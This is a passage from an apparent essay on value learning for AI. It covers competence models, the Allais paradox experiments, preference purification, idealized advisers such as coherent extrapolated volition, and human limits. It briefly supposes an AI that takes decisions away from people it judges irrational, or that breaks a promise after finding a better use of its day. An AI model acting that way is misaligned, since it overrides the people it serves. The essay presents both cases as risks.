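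Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements about their own values and rationality are unstable. In a 1983 study, the order of the questions affected people's answers. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in a well-known puzzle were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour by other people in systematically different ways. An account built on what people say will therefore depend partly on who asked them and how.

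Asking people is still useful. In the umbrella example, a person who says the chance of rain is about 20% gives the AI information that their choices didn't reveal. Most of us would believe them, because they have no reason to lie. When endorsement is the standard, what a person says after thinking also deserves more weight than what they do in front of a cake. But we still have to decide which behaviour to trust, because the behaviour itself doesn't settle that.

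### Adding assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. If a colleague announces a diet on Monday and eats three slices of cake on Tuesday, nearly everyone in the office will call it a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to people as much as to an AI, so the two researchers conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

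A few assumptions would resolve much of the ambiguity in the cake example. If people don't reliably choose what they want least, we can rule out the perverse account. If a person's calm, repeated statements count for more than what they do when tempted, and later regret is a sign of a mistake, then someone who regrets the cake every time probably wanted the salad. Researchers already build assumptions of this general kind into systems that infer goals from behaviour.

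The assumptions also have to cover cases where someone has manipulated the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a shopper who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert. Either the advert gave the shopper a new want, which the purchase satisfied, or it pushed them into acting against the wants they already had. Both accounts fit the purchase. An AI that assumes people always buy what they want will conclude that successful manipulation served the shopper's wants. But if an AI assumes that people are often irrational, and its only aim is to serve the goals it attributes to them, it will have a reason to take decisions away from them.

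A wrong assumption can be worse than none, because it may make the AI confident as well as mistaken. Facts about people's behaviour alone do not fix one competence model. But facts about people, combined with assumptions that nearly everyone shares, may narrow the choice to a few models that agree about most of what an AI should do. These models will probably still disagree about some cases. For example, a friend from the gym may say that eating the cake was the lapse, while a grandmother may say that the diet was, even if both know the person very well.

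## Do people accept the idealized answer after thinking about it?

Most people would agree that a choice was a mistake if the person who made it takes it back after thinking it over. Researchers could use this assumption to choose between competence models that fit the same behaviour. They could also test the premise about limits directly, by explaining the idealized answer to people and seeing whether they adopt it. In experiments, people have accepted simple rules of rational choice much more readily than some of the choices those rules require.

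### Could human competence be irrational?

In 1981, the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that no experiment could show people's underlying competence at reasoning to be irrational. The journal published 29 commentaries with his paper, including some by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Peter Wason, whose experiments had seemed to show such irrationality.

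*Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, reprinted 2012) treats reasoning much as Chomsky treated language. Cohen thought that a theory of how people ought to reason can only be based on their considered intuitions about which inferences are sound. A psychologist's theory of people's reasoning competence starts from the same intuitions and leaves out the slips. Since both theories idealize the same evidence, they should arrive at the same rules. People still reason badly when they are tired, confused or untrained in statistics, but on this view their competence can't be at fault. If Cohen was right, an AI that ran an accurate model of that competence would reason by rules that people endorse.

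The argument relies on reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of rules and judgements that Nelson Goodman described for logic in 1955, before Rawls applied it to justice. Suppose someone accepts the rule that if A implies B, and B is true, then A is true. Being a dog implies having four legs, and the neighbour's cat has four legs, so the rule implies that the cat is a dog, and they drop the rule. In other cases they may keep the rule and drop the judgement. They might think that a flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood, then notice that every flood caused by an earthquake is a flood, so it can't be more likely.

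Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people can settle on bad rules this way. Many gamblers believe that a six is due after a long run without one. An American logic textbook of 1874 taught the same rule, so its author had presumably thought about it and kept it. Cohen regarded such errors as illusions that people give up once someone draws out their other intuitions, such as that earlier throws don't affect the next one. That is probably true of most gamblers, but it is a prediction about what happens when someone reasons with them, and it could be false.

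In a 1996 book, the philosopher Edward Stein argued that a theory of how people ought to reason idealizes differently from a theory of what untrained people know about reasoning. The first can draw on probability theory, philosophical arguments and the track record of different methods, which the second must leave out because most people have never come across them. The two theories can therefore start from the same intuitions and end up with different rules. Cohen had tried to prevent this in 1981 by counting only ordinary people's own intuitions, an approach philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium.

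One of Cohen's examples shows how relying on intuitions like these can lead to mistakes. Your symptoms mean that you have either disease A or disease B, and A is nineteen times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for both diseases reports that you have B. Cohen thought you should take the treatment for B, because you care about your own case and not about how common the diseases are. But out of 100 patients with these symptoms, 95 have A and 5 have B. The test wrongly reports B for 19 of the 95 and correctly reports it for 4 of the 5, so 19 of the 23 patients with your result have A. Cohen's rule would give most of these 23 patients the wrong treatment, and he endorsed it even though he had written a good deal about probability.

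The more modest idea that people know more than their performance suggests has better support. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, points out that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognizing justified ones. An AI could then offer answers that people wouldn't have reached themselves but would accept as soon as they saw them.

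### The Allais choices

The best-known test of whether people accept an idealized rule of choice comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. At a symposium in Paris in May 1952, he put some hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, a statistician who was working out the axioms of expected utility theory, the basic rules that its other results follow from. Savage later presented the choices as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which wins.

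| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and the bigger prize is only slightly less likely. No utility function fits both choices. Let U be the person's utility for each prize, with U(nothing) = 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

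U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.89 × U($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 × U($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000)

But preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.10 × U($2,500,000) is greater than 0.11 × U($500,000), which is the opposite.

Savage's axioms include the sure-thing principle. If two gambles give the same result in some event, that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100 (the last column of the table), and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On the other tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses these choices to show what the axioms imply, not to dismiss them.

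Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage first chose Gambles 1 and 4, which broke the theory's own rule. After thinking about the tickets, Savage became convinced that this was an error and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This is what the premise about limits predicts, since a person saw the idealized answer, understood it and adopted it, although the person in this case had invented the theory.

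Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed fortune, while someone who takes Gamble 4 and wins nothing has little to blame themselves for. A defender of expected utility could make the choices fit the theory by counting "nothing, after giving up a guaranteed fortune" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". But if defenders can redescribe outcomes this way whenever a choice breaks an axiom, accepting the axiom no longer rules out any choice.

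### Arguing with the participants

Kenneth MacCrimmon tested business executives on the axioms of a decision theory built, like Savage's, on personal probability and utility (*Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, 1968). The executives made choices designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms, then discussed their choices with MacCrimmon and could change them. They often wanted to correct their violations, especially of transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But it is hard to tell how much the argument persuaded them and how much they were deferring to MacCrimmon.

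In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the discussion with written arguments. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case against it. When everyone chose again, few people changed their minds, and breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

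The earlier test had a small sample and used imaginary money, so researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated it with 147 people and real payments, and published the results in 2024. The share of participants who broke the principle was 41% both before and after reading the arguments, but many people changed their choices. Of the 60 who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to following the principle, and of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 switched to the choices it defended.

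Reflection reduced the violations that looked like slips but increased the ones that people could give a reason for. Savage's argument persuaded most of the people who had chosen Gambles 2 and 3 to correct their choices. That pattern also breaks the principle, but nobody has a good argument for it. People who had made Allais's choices were harder to persuade, and others switched to those choices. The two groups had been similar in size beforehand, but after the arguments, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 chose Gambles 2 and 3.

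### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) wanted participants to choose their own rules rather than be told how to behave. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six axioms drawn as patterns of coloured circles. Each circle stood for an unknown gamble with prizes of up to $30. Participants decided whether to have each axiom determine their choices or to choose for themselves, knowing that either could determine their pay.

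They then chose between actual gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations. Whenever someone broke an axiom they had wanted to follow, the program displayed the axiom and the choices side by side. The participant could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both, or do neither.

The six axioms were:

- Consistency: make the same choice when the same pair of gambles comes up again.
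- Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick a gamble from three, still pick it when one of the other two is gone.
- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with something else in both shouldn't change your choice.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of something else.
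- Dominance: choose the gamble that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some.

Allais's choices conflict with both branch independence and independence. The table gives the results for each axiom. The last three columns show how people responded to each violation of an axiom they had wanted to follow. These columns don't always add up to 100% because a few people made changes that didn't fit any of the three.

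| Axiom | Wanted it | Broke it, among those who wanted it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

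Wanting to follow an axiom didn't make people any more likely to follow it. Overall, when people's choices conflicted with an axiom they wanted to follow, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes by the person's own standards, though they don't claim that all of them are.

Dominance had the worst record, although it was the most popular axiom and seems the hardest to argue with. Few people probably want a worse chance of every prize, so participants may not have seen that the rule they had approved applied to the gambles in front of them. Some may also have been tired. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last.

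### Would people accept any rule?

People might approve of a rule just because an experimenter offers it, and then change their choices to look consistent. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C would get C rather than A. On average, only 11% of participants wanted these opposite rules, which is reassuring. But only 39% wanted all six axioms and none of the opposites, according to the paper's appendix.

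A further online experiment with 500 people had more worrying results. In it, 75% wanted to follow the independence axiom and 25% wanted to follow its opposite. When their choices conflicted with the rule they had picked, people changed the choices to fit in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. So for this axiom, some of the corrections may have had little to do with the merits of the rule.

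Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They gave participants who had broken an axiom equal weight, whether they had broken it once or many times. People corrected their choices clearly more often for an axiom than for its opposite only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The comparison is largely uninformative for consistency, because hardly anyone had wanted the opposite rule.

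Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. The main result held up, since people corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. But 51% of participants had said they wanted the opposite rule, which would take away the gamble they liked best. When so many people approve of a rule like that, their approval is weak evidence of endorsement. Their response to seeing the rule applied to their own choices is better evidence, and even then most of them left their choices unchanged.

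### Giving people a reason to disagree

An experiment can also favour the axioms by leaving out the reasons for breaking them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, made several changes to avoid this. They dropped the axioms' absurd opposites, which may have made the real axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They had all participants review all their choices, whether or not they had broken an axiom. They also presented the gambles so that regret was easy to foresee.

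One gamble, for example, pays €30 with a 20% chance, €9 with a 42% chance, and otherwise nothing. The other is the same except that the chance of €9 is only 38%. Dominance favours the first. But a single random number decides what both gambles pay, and for a fifth of the possible numbers, the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on the €30 might prefer the second.

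Among 237 students in Bonn, approval of the axioms ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up wanting the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up not wanting the axiom. About 70% of the violations that clearly fit one of these categories were intentional. The share was 91% for branch independence, 73% for transitivity and 45% for dominance.

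These figures probably overstate how many people had considered the axioms and rejected them. Someone who declined the assistant, broke the axiom and then clicked through the revision screens without changing anything would count as an intentional violator. People can also decline an assistant because they like making their own choices, without objecting to the axiom. When the analysis included only people who had wanted the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. But that restriction probably understates rejection, because it leaves out the people most likely to object.

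The results for dominance are easier to interpret. Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people in a plainer format, which listed the prizes in order and didn't show which ones occurred together. None of them violated dominance. This suggests that dominance fared poorly in Ohio mostly because people didn't notice that one gamble was better than the other, a mistake an AI could safely correct.

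Dominance loses much of its appeal when a choice affects someone else. Suppose you and a stranger are in a prisoner's dilemma where each of you can keep £1 or have the experimenter give the other person £2. Keeping the £1 is the dominant choice because it leaves you with more money whatever the stranger does. But if you both keep it, you each get £1 instead of £2. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez had 450 people play games like this and another 450 play games about contributing to a shared fund. They offered participants one rule that always chose the dominant option and another that favoured what was better for everyone, then let them reconsider any conflicts.

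According to *Mistakes versus Preferences in Economic Games*, 31% of choices in the prisoner's dilemmas broke dominance, and people corrected 21% of these. In the games about a shared fund, 77% of choices broke dominance, and people corrected only 4% of these. Dominance was applied here as if each player's goal were their own money, but many of these players presumably also cared about fairness or the other people. An AI that enforced dominance for them would be applying a sound rule to the wrong goal.

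### Does better understanding lead to agreement?

If people reject an axiom only because they don't understand it, those who understand it best should be the most likely to accept it. Keith Stanovich and Richard West took this idea from Slovic and Tversky and used it to test competing standards of rationality. In a 1999 paper, they checked whether people with higher scores for cognitive ability and reflective thinking gave the standard answer more often, and whether people moved towards that answer after reading arguments for and against it.

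For several well-known problems, both checks supported the standard answer. Better reasoners are also more likely to give the standard answer in the selection task. The clearest exceptions were some base-rate problems like Cohen's two diseases, where better reasoners were not clearly more likely to give the answer that Bayes' rule requires. But counting patients shows that Bayes' rule is right about the two diseases, so comparing better and worse reasoners can fail to support a correct answer when even able people find the problem confusing.

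The evidence on independence is mixed. In the online experiment, people who correctly answered more of Nielsen and Rehbeck's eight questions about the instructions were more likely to want independence and less likely to want its opposite. But the researchers also gave people ten puzzles that tend to have a tempting wrong answer. When people found that they had broken independence, those with below-average puzzle scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%, while those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%.

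The more reflective participants liked the axiom in general but were no more likely to change their choices to fit it than to abandon it. Those who changed their choices took 28 seconds on average to make their first click, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a quick decision can be a sign of a strong preference. It could also mean that people trusted the axiom without working through it. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the axiom had been the most troubling to make, and switched them all to follow it. That sounds like real endorsement, though perhaps of having some rule to rely on when a choice is hard.

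Evidence from more realistic decisions also supports the independence axiom. Herweg and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Daniel Benjamin, Miles Kimball and a colleague, in which people were offered the same risky investment in simple and compound forms. People often chose differently in the two forms, but when they saw both together, their revisions on average moved towards what the axiom implies. Participants weren't told the axiom, so they weren't deferring to a rule, although pointing out an inconsistency puts some pressure on people to remove it.

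### From an axiom to its consequences

Someone who accepts an axiom has thought of only a few of the cases it applies to, and several harmless-looking axioms together can have consequences that none of them suggests alone. The economist Matthew Rabin gave an example in 2000. Suppose a person always turns down a coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $110, however rich they are. This seems like ordinary caution. But if they maximize expected utility and care only about their final wealth, they must also turn down a coin toss that would lose them $1,000 or win them any amount, however large. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth implies that the value of an extra dollar falls so fast as they get richer that no prize could make up for the risk of losing $1,000.

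Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. People could avoid it by taking the small bet, caring about gains and losses as well as final wealth, or giving up an axiom. Logic requires them to change something but doesn't determine what. Savage faced the same choice in 1952 and kept the axiom, while Allais kept the preferences.

People who leave a conflict between a rule and their own choice unresolved may not be confused. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the view of Itzhak Gilboa and two colleagues that a person can value a rule in general and still make an exception to it. An AI that derived its behaviour from the axioms could not make such exceptions. With unlimited computing power, it would also find every consequence of the axioms, including those its user had never considered.

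Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a retirement adviser could improve someone's savings by enforcing expected utility. Their participants gave mixed support for enforcing it. Although 83% wanted their choices made according to the independence axiom, these same people kept their own choices in 63% of the conflicts with the axiom, even after seeing which option it implied.

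## Do a person's values survive when the limits are removed?

If researchers agreed on the right competence model of someone's reasoning, an AI could run it without limits on memory, attention or self-control to find out what that person would then want. Some economists already try to do this on a small scale. Their critics doubt that there is always an answer, and philosophers have asked why the actual person should care about it if there is.

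### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

People's choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Students who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while those who could choose between the mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake.

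Many economists respond by working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treating that as what the person wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) points out that there is no explicit consensus on what purified preferences are. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler consider a decision bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Since the manager has to put something there, Sunstein and Thaler want her to choose what makes customers better off by the customers' own judgement.

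Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. They then give Joe the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and every published fact, and change nothing else about him. They call the result SuperReasoner.

SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but the theory of rational choice has no formula for weighing one against the other. It requires people to be consistent but doesn't specify how much they should like cake. So SuperReasoner may find that his reasons don't favour either dish. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by choosing it. His choice can therefore depend on the display, as Joe's does.

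A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must have a settled preference between any two dishes. SuperReasoner would then have to adopt one, arbitrarily if necessary. That would make him consistent, but we would have no way to discover which preference he would adopt, and it would hardly be one Joe had held all along.

Infante and colleagues think purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists can explain many of the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons. Slow, deliberate System 2 thinking evolved after System 1 and seems mainly to support it, so there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce the inner agent's consistent preferences by itself.

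They also re-examine how Leonard Savage resolved the conflict between preferring Gamble 1 and preferring Gamble 4 in the Allais choices. Savage imagined a third choice, between a gift of $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the gift, so he settled on Gambles 1 and 3. But that preference was only another inclination, and someone who trusted a different one could have settled on Gambles 2 and 4, which are just as consistent.

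The cafeteria argument doesn't apply to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same electricity from a more expensive supplier have probably made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The case of SuperReasoner also shows only that a person without limits *could* lack a settled preference, not how often this would happen.

### Boxes of fruit and compound interest

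The economist Douglas Bernheim defends a version of behavioural welfare economics that doesn't need an inner rational agent. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), he suggests that people weigh the many aspects of their lives only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The weights can vary with the circumstances, so there may be no "true preferences" to find.

People can still make mistakes on this view. Norma, for example, likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers that the yellow box contains bananas, but it contains pears, and the red box contains apples. Her judgement about the boxes was wrong by the standard of her own judgement about fruit. Bernheim calls a judgement indirect if it is about a means, such as a box, and direct if it is about something a person wants for its own sake. He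 argues that behavioural economists have found many faulty indirect judgements but have never shown that a direct judgement, such as how much someone likes apples, is mistaken.

Bernheim's method discards choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options and keeps the rest, even if they conflict. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone will accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, the method values the object at between $3 and $5 to them and does not narrow the range further. An AI using this method could safely buy the object for them at $2 and refuse it at $10. The method would give no answer at $4, or on whether Joe should eat cake or fruit.

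Thoma (2020) argues that this method, with some rethinking of its foundations, withstands Robert Sugden's criticism. But the method has to identify misunderstandings, and in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden questions whether it can. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions. For example, one description might be that $100 will become $197 in ten years, and the other that it will earn 7% a year over that time. People who don't understand compound interest often can't tell that these are equivalent. For them, the researchers treated the valuation of the plain payout as correct.

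Sugden replies that a payout and a rate of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. Untrained people don't value an investment by doing a financial calculation and getting one step wrong, so there is no step to correct. He is probably right about how people think, but someone who discovers that 7% a year nearly doubles their money would often say they had misjudged the investment. Someone who already knew the payout would have less reason to change their mind on hearing the rate.

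Sugden's deeper objection is that people's sense of what matters in life may depend on context as much as their choice of lunch does. If so, purification can't reliably start from people's direct judgements. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) describes someone choosing between two flats. One is small, with a short commute and tasteful fixtures. The other is large and close to nature, with a long commute and tacky fixtures. The flat-hunter prefers the small flat after an annoying journey to work and the large one after seeing pictures of the countryside.

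Thoma thinks purified preferences make most sense as the preferences a person *should* have, so they need not already be in the person's head. But even if rationality requires the flat-hunter to settle on one preference, it may not determine which. Until they do, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them. An AI that picked a flat would then be making the decision for them, however much computing power it used.

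### Advice from a better-informed self

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what an idealized version of them would want them to want. The idealized version has full and vivid knowledge of the person's situation and makes no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

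Railton treats the idealized Lonnie as an adviser to the actual Lonnie and doesn't ask what the adviser would want for himself. The distinction matters because removing someone's limits also changes what they need. A version of you who knew every street in the city wouldn't need a map but would want you to take one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that even leading critics of these theories consider the adviser approach an improvement on asking what the idealized person would choose for themselves.

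Michael Smith used a similar adviser in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that you have reason to do whatever your fully rational self would want you to do in your actual circumstances. Suppose you have just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and feel like hitting your opponent with your racket. A fully rational person would walk over and shake hands. But if you would lose your temper once you got close, your fully rational self would want you to leave the court. Smith also expected that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. SuperReasoner makes this look doubtful, since better reasoning doesn't settle even a simple preference like what he wants for lunch.

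In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having an AI work out the adviser's opinion for all of humanity at once. He called the target "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. In a simple case like Norma's, someone asks for box A because they think it holds the diamond they want, but the diamond is in box B, so the AI should hand over box B.

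The harder cases come from Yudkowsky's condition that people had "grown up further together". Railton's adviser mostly corrects factual mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky's extrapolation also lets people's values develop. Yudkowsky saw that the result could be far from what anyone wants now, and he used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. Explaining why you have given someone box B takes one sentence, but if a wish took years of education to explain, the person would at first have to accept it on trust and could not yet endorse it.

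### Can one adviser know every life?

In 1994, David Sobel argued that nobody could have all the knowledge such an adviser needs. To say which life would be best for you, the adviser has to know what each one is like from the inside. But living some lives makes it impossible to know others in that way. Sobel's example is an Amish life led in ignorance of the alternatives. Someone who has lived in a city can move to an Amish farm, but they can't experience it as a person who has known nothing else would.

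The adviser could try living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and remembering them all at the end. Sobel doubted that this would help. Somebody who suddenly remembered a thousand lives would be in a strange state, and we have no particular reason to trust how they would rank those lives.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that facts affect people differently depending on their character. A shy person and a bold one could learn everything about life on the stage and react in opposite ways. If your adviser keeps your character, there may be lives they can't fully appreciate. If they take on whatever character each life requires, it isn't clear that they are still you, or why their opinion should carry special weight with you.

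These objections are stronger against an all-knowing adviser than against one with limited knowledge. Lonnie's adviser has to know about dehydration and milk, not about every possible life. Fumagalli therefore rejects "ideal" preferences, which would require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, but defends "informed" ones, which rest on accurate information and careful judgement and may be incomplete or partly inconsistent. The amount of information needed can vary with the person and the choice.

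This defence supports an AI that explains the milk to Lonnie much more than it supports one that removes all of a person's limits and obeys the idealized version that results, because the second AI relies on the kind of adviser Fumagalli gives up.

### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealize people's wants. We have a good reason to idealize when we are trying to detect something. For example, we take a thermometer out of direct sunlight because sunlight makes the reading differ from the actual air temperature. But many philosophers who appeal to idealized advisers think that being wanted *makes* something good for a person, not that wants detect what is good. Enoch argued that, on this view, it is hard to see why wants formed under special conditions should count for more than the wants people actually have. It isn't enough to say that idealizing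 gives more plausible results, because a theory should explain why those results are right.

Sobel, though a critic of all-knowing advisers, offered a reply in 2009. People want things because of what they think those things are like. Lonnie wants milk only because he thinks it will bring relief. With better information, he would be responding to what milk is really like. This seems a good reason to correct his factual beliefs, but a weaker reason to make him think a million times faster or change his character, since neither is needed to tell him about milk.

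Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) starts from a view much like Railton's and argues that people would still have to make up their own minds. There are many ways to idealize a person, and the resulting advisers may disagree. You could ask an idealized self which way is best, but you would first have to choose which self to ask. Carlsmith imagines a vastly expanded version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose conclusions might strike the actual Joe as alien or repellent. The actual Joe isn't obliged to agree just because galaxy Joe descends from him.

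Carlsmith still sees a lot of value in reflection. An adviser can point out a fact you missed or show you where a principle leads, and you may be glad of it. But some of what you end up valuing will depend on what you decide to stand for, because no earlier fact about your idealized values settles it. An AI could act on this by giving people the adviser's reasons in a form they can follow and letting them judge, whereas an AI that had only the adviser's verdict would be asking them to obey.

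### Practices that answer to limits

People without limits might also lose interest in things that only make sense for someone with limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape what is distinctive about human intelligence. People have limited time, so they must learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each has only one brain, and limited communication, because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another.

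Griffiths traces familiar human abilities to limits on time, computation and communication. People have to learn from a few examples because their time is short, and they break problems into parts because their computation is limited. A computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, but it looks up the shortest solutions in a huge table with little structure. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, following methods that fit in a short booklet and set intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. A mind with enough computing power wouldn't need intermediate goals, because it could plan all the way to the end. Limited communication helps explain teaching, language, writing and the division of labour.

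This argument is about intelligence, and Griffiths doesn't claim that people's values depend on their limits in the same way. But many practices that people value seem to be responses to the same limits, so we can ask what would happen to those practices if the limits were removed.

Division of labour lets people specialize, so a surgeon can spend years learning what patients have no time to learn. If anyone could copy a surgeon's skill in a minute, patients would be delighted, but the surgeon might feel a loss, because they partly valued being good at something other people needed.

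Habits reduce how much people have to think. Bernheim suggests that someone who nearly always prefers apples to pears may adopt the rule of choosing apples. If thinking took no effort, they could drop the rule and be slightly better off. But a family that has dinner together every Friday would lose something if they reconsidered it each week, even if they always decided to have the dinner, because they value not having to decide.

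Even hopefulness may partly compensate for a limit on how far ahead people can plan. Griffiths described a model of someone making choices about a twenty-year career who can plan only five years ahead. In the model, this person does better if they overestimate the chance of good outcomes. If they could plan all twenty years, they would no longer need this bias, but they might still want to be hopeful.

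The effect on promises depends on which limit is removed. Suppose you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, and the friend hires a van. If you could think faster, the promise would still have a point, because you might find something better to do on Saturday and your friend couldn't see whether you would turn up. If your friend could read your mind, they would learn less from the promise. But you could still change your mind on Friday night, and most people think a promise gives you a reason not to.

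Trust depends even more on limited communication. Someone who could see everything their partner did would have no need to trust them. Many people wouldn't want that ability or want their partner to have it, because they want to be trusted. For them, being unable to see everything is part of what makes the relationship good.

People sometimes keep a practice after the limit that led to it is gone, which is some evidence that they value the practice for itself. For example, speedcubers still compete with 50-move methods even though a computer can show them a shorter solution. By contrast, hardly anyone still does long division for pleasure.

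An AI that works for people still has to deal with their limits, even if it doesn't share them. Copies of an AI that can inspect each other's plans may have little use for promises among themselves, but people who can't inspect those plans rely on promises. If the AI promises to help someone move on Saturday and then finds a better use for the day, that person is left with a hired van and no help, however good the AI's calculation was.

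### Goals that change with understanding

Removing limits would be safer if people's ability to think could grow without changing their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests that this is possible, since it holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky distinguishes a strong form, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. The opposite view is that goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

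Jessica Taylor, who early on described the hope for an AI that reasons like an idealized human, rejects both the strong form and the opposite view. Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" is that agents don't tend to divide neatly into goals that stay fixed and beliefs that converge with intelligence, because they also have parts that change as they think but don't all converge.

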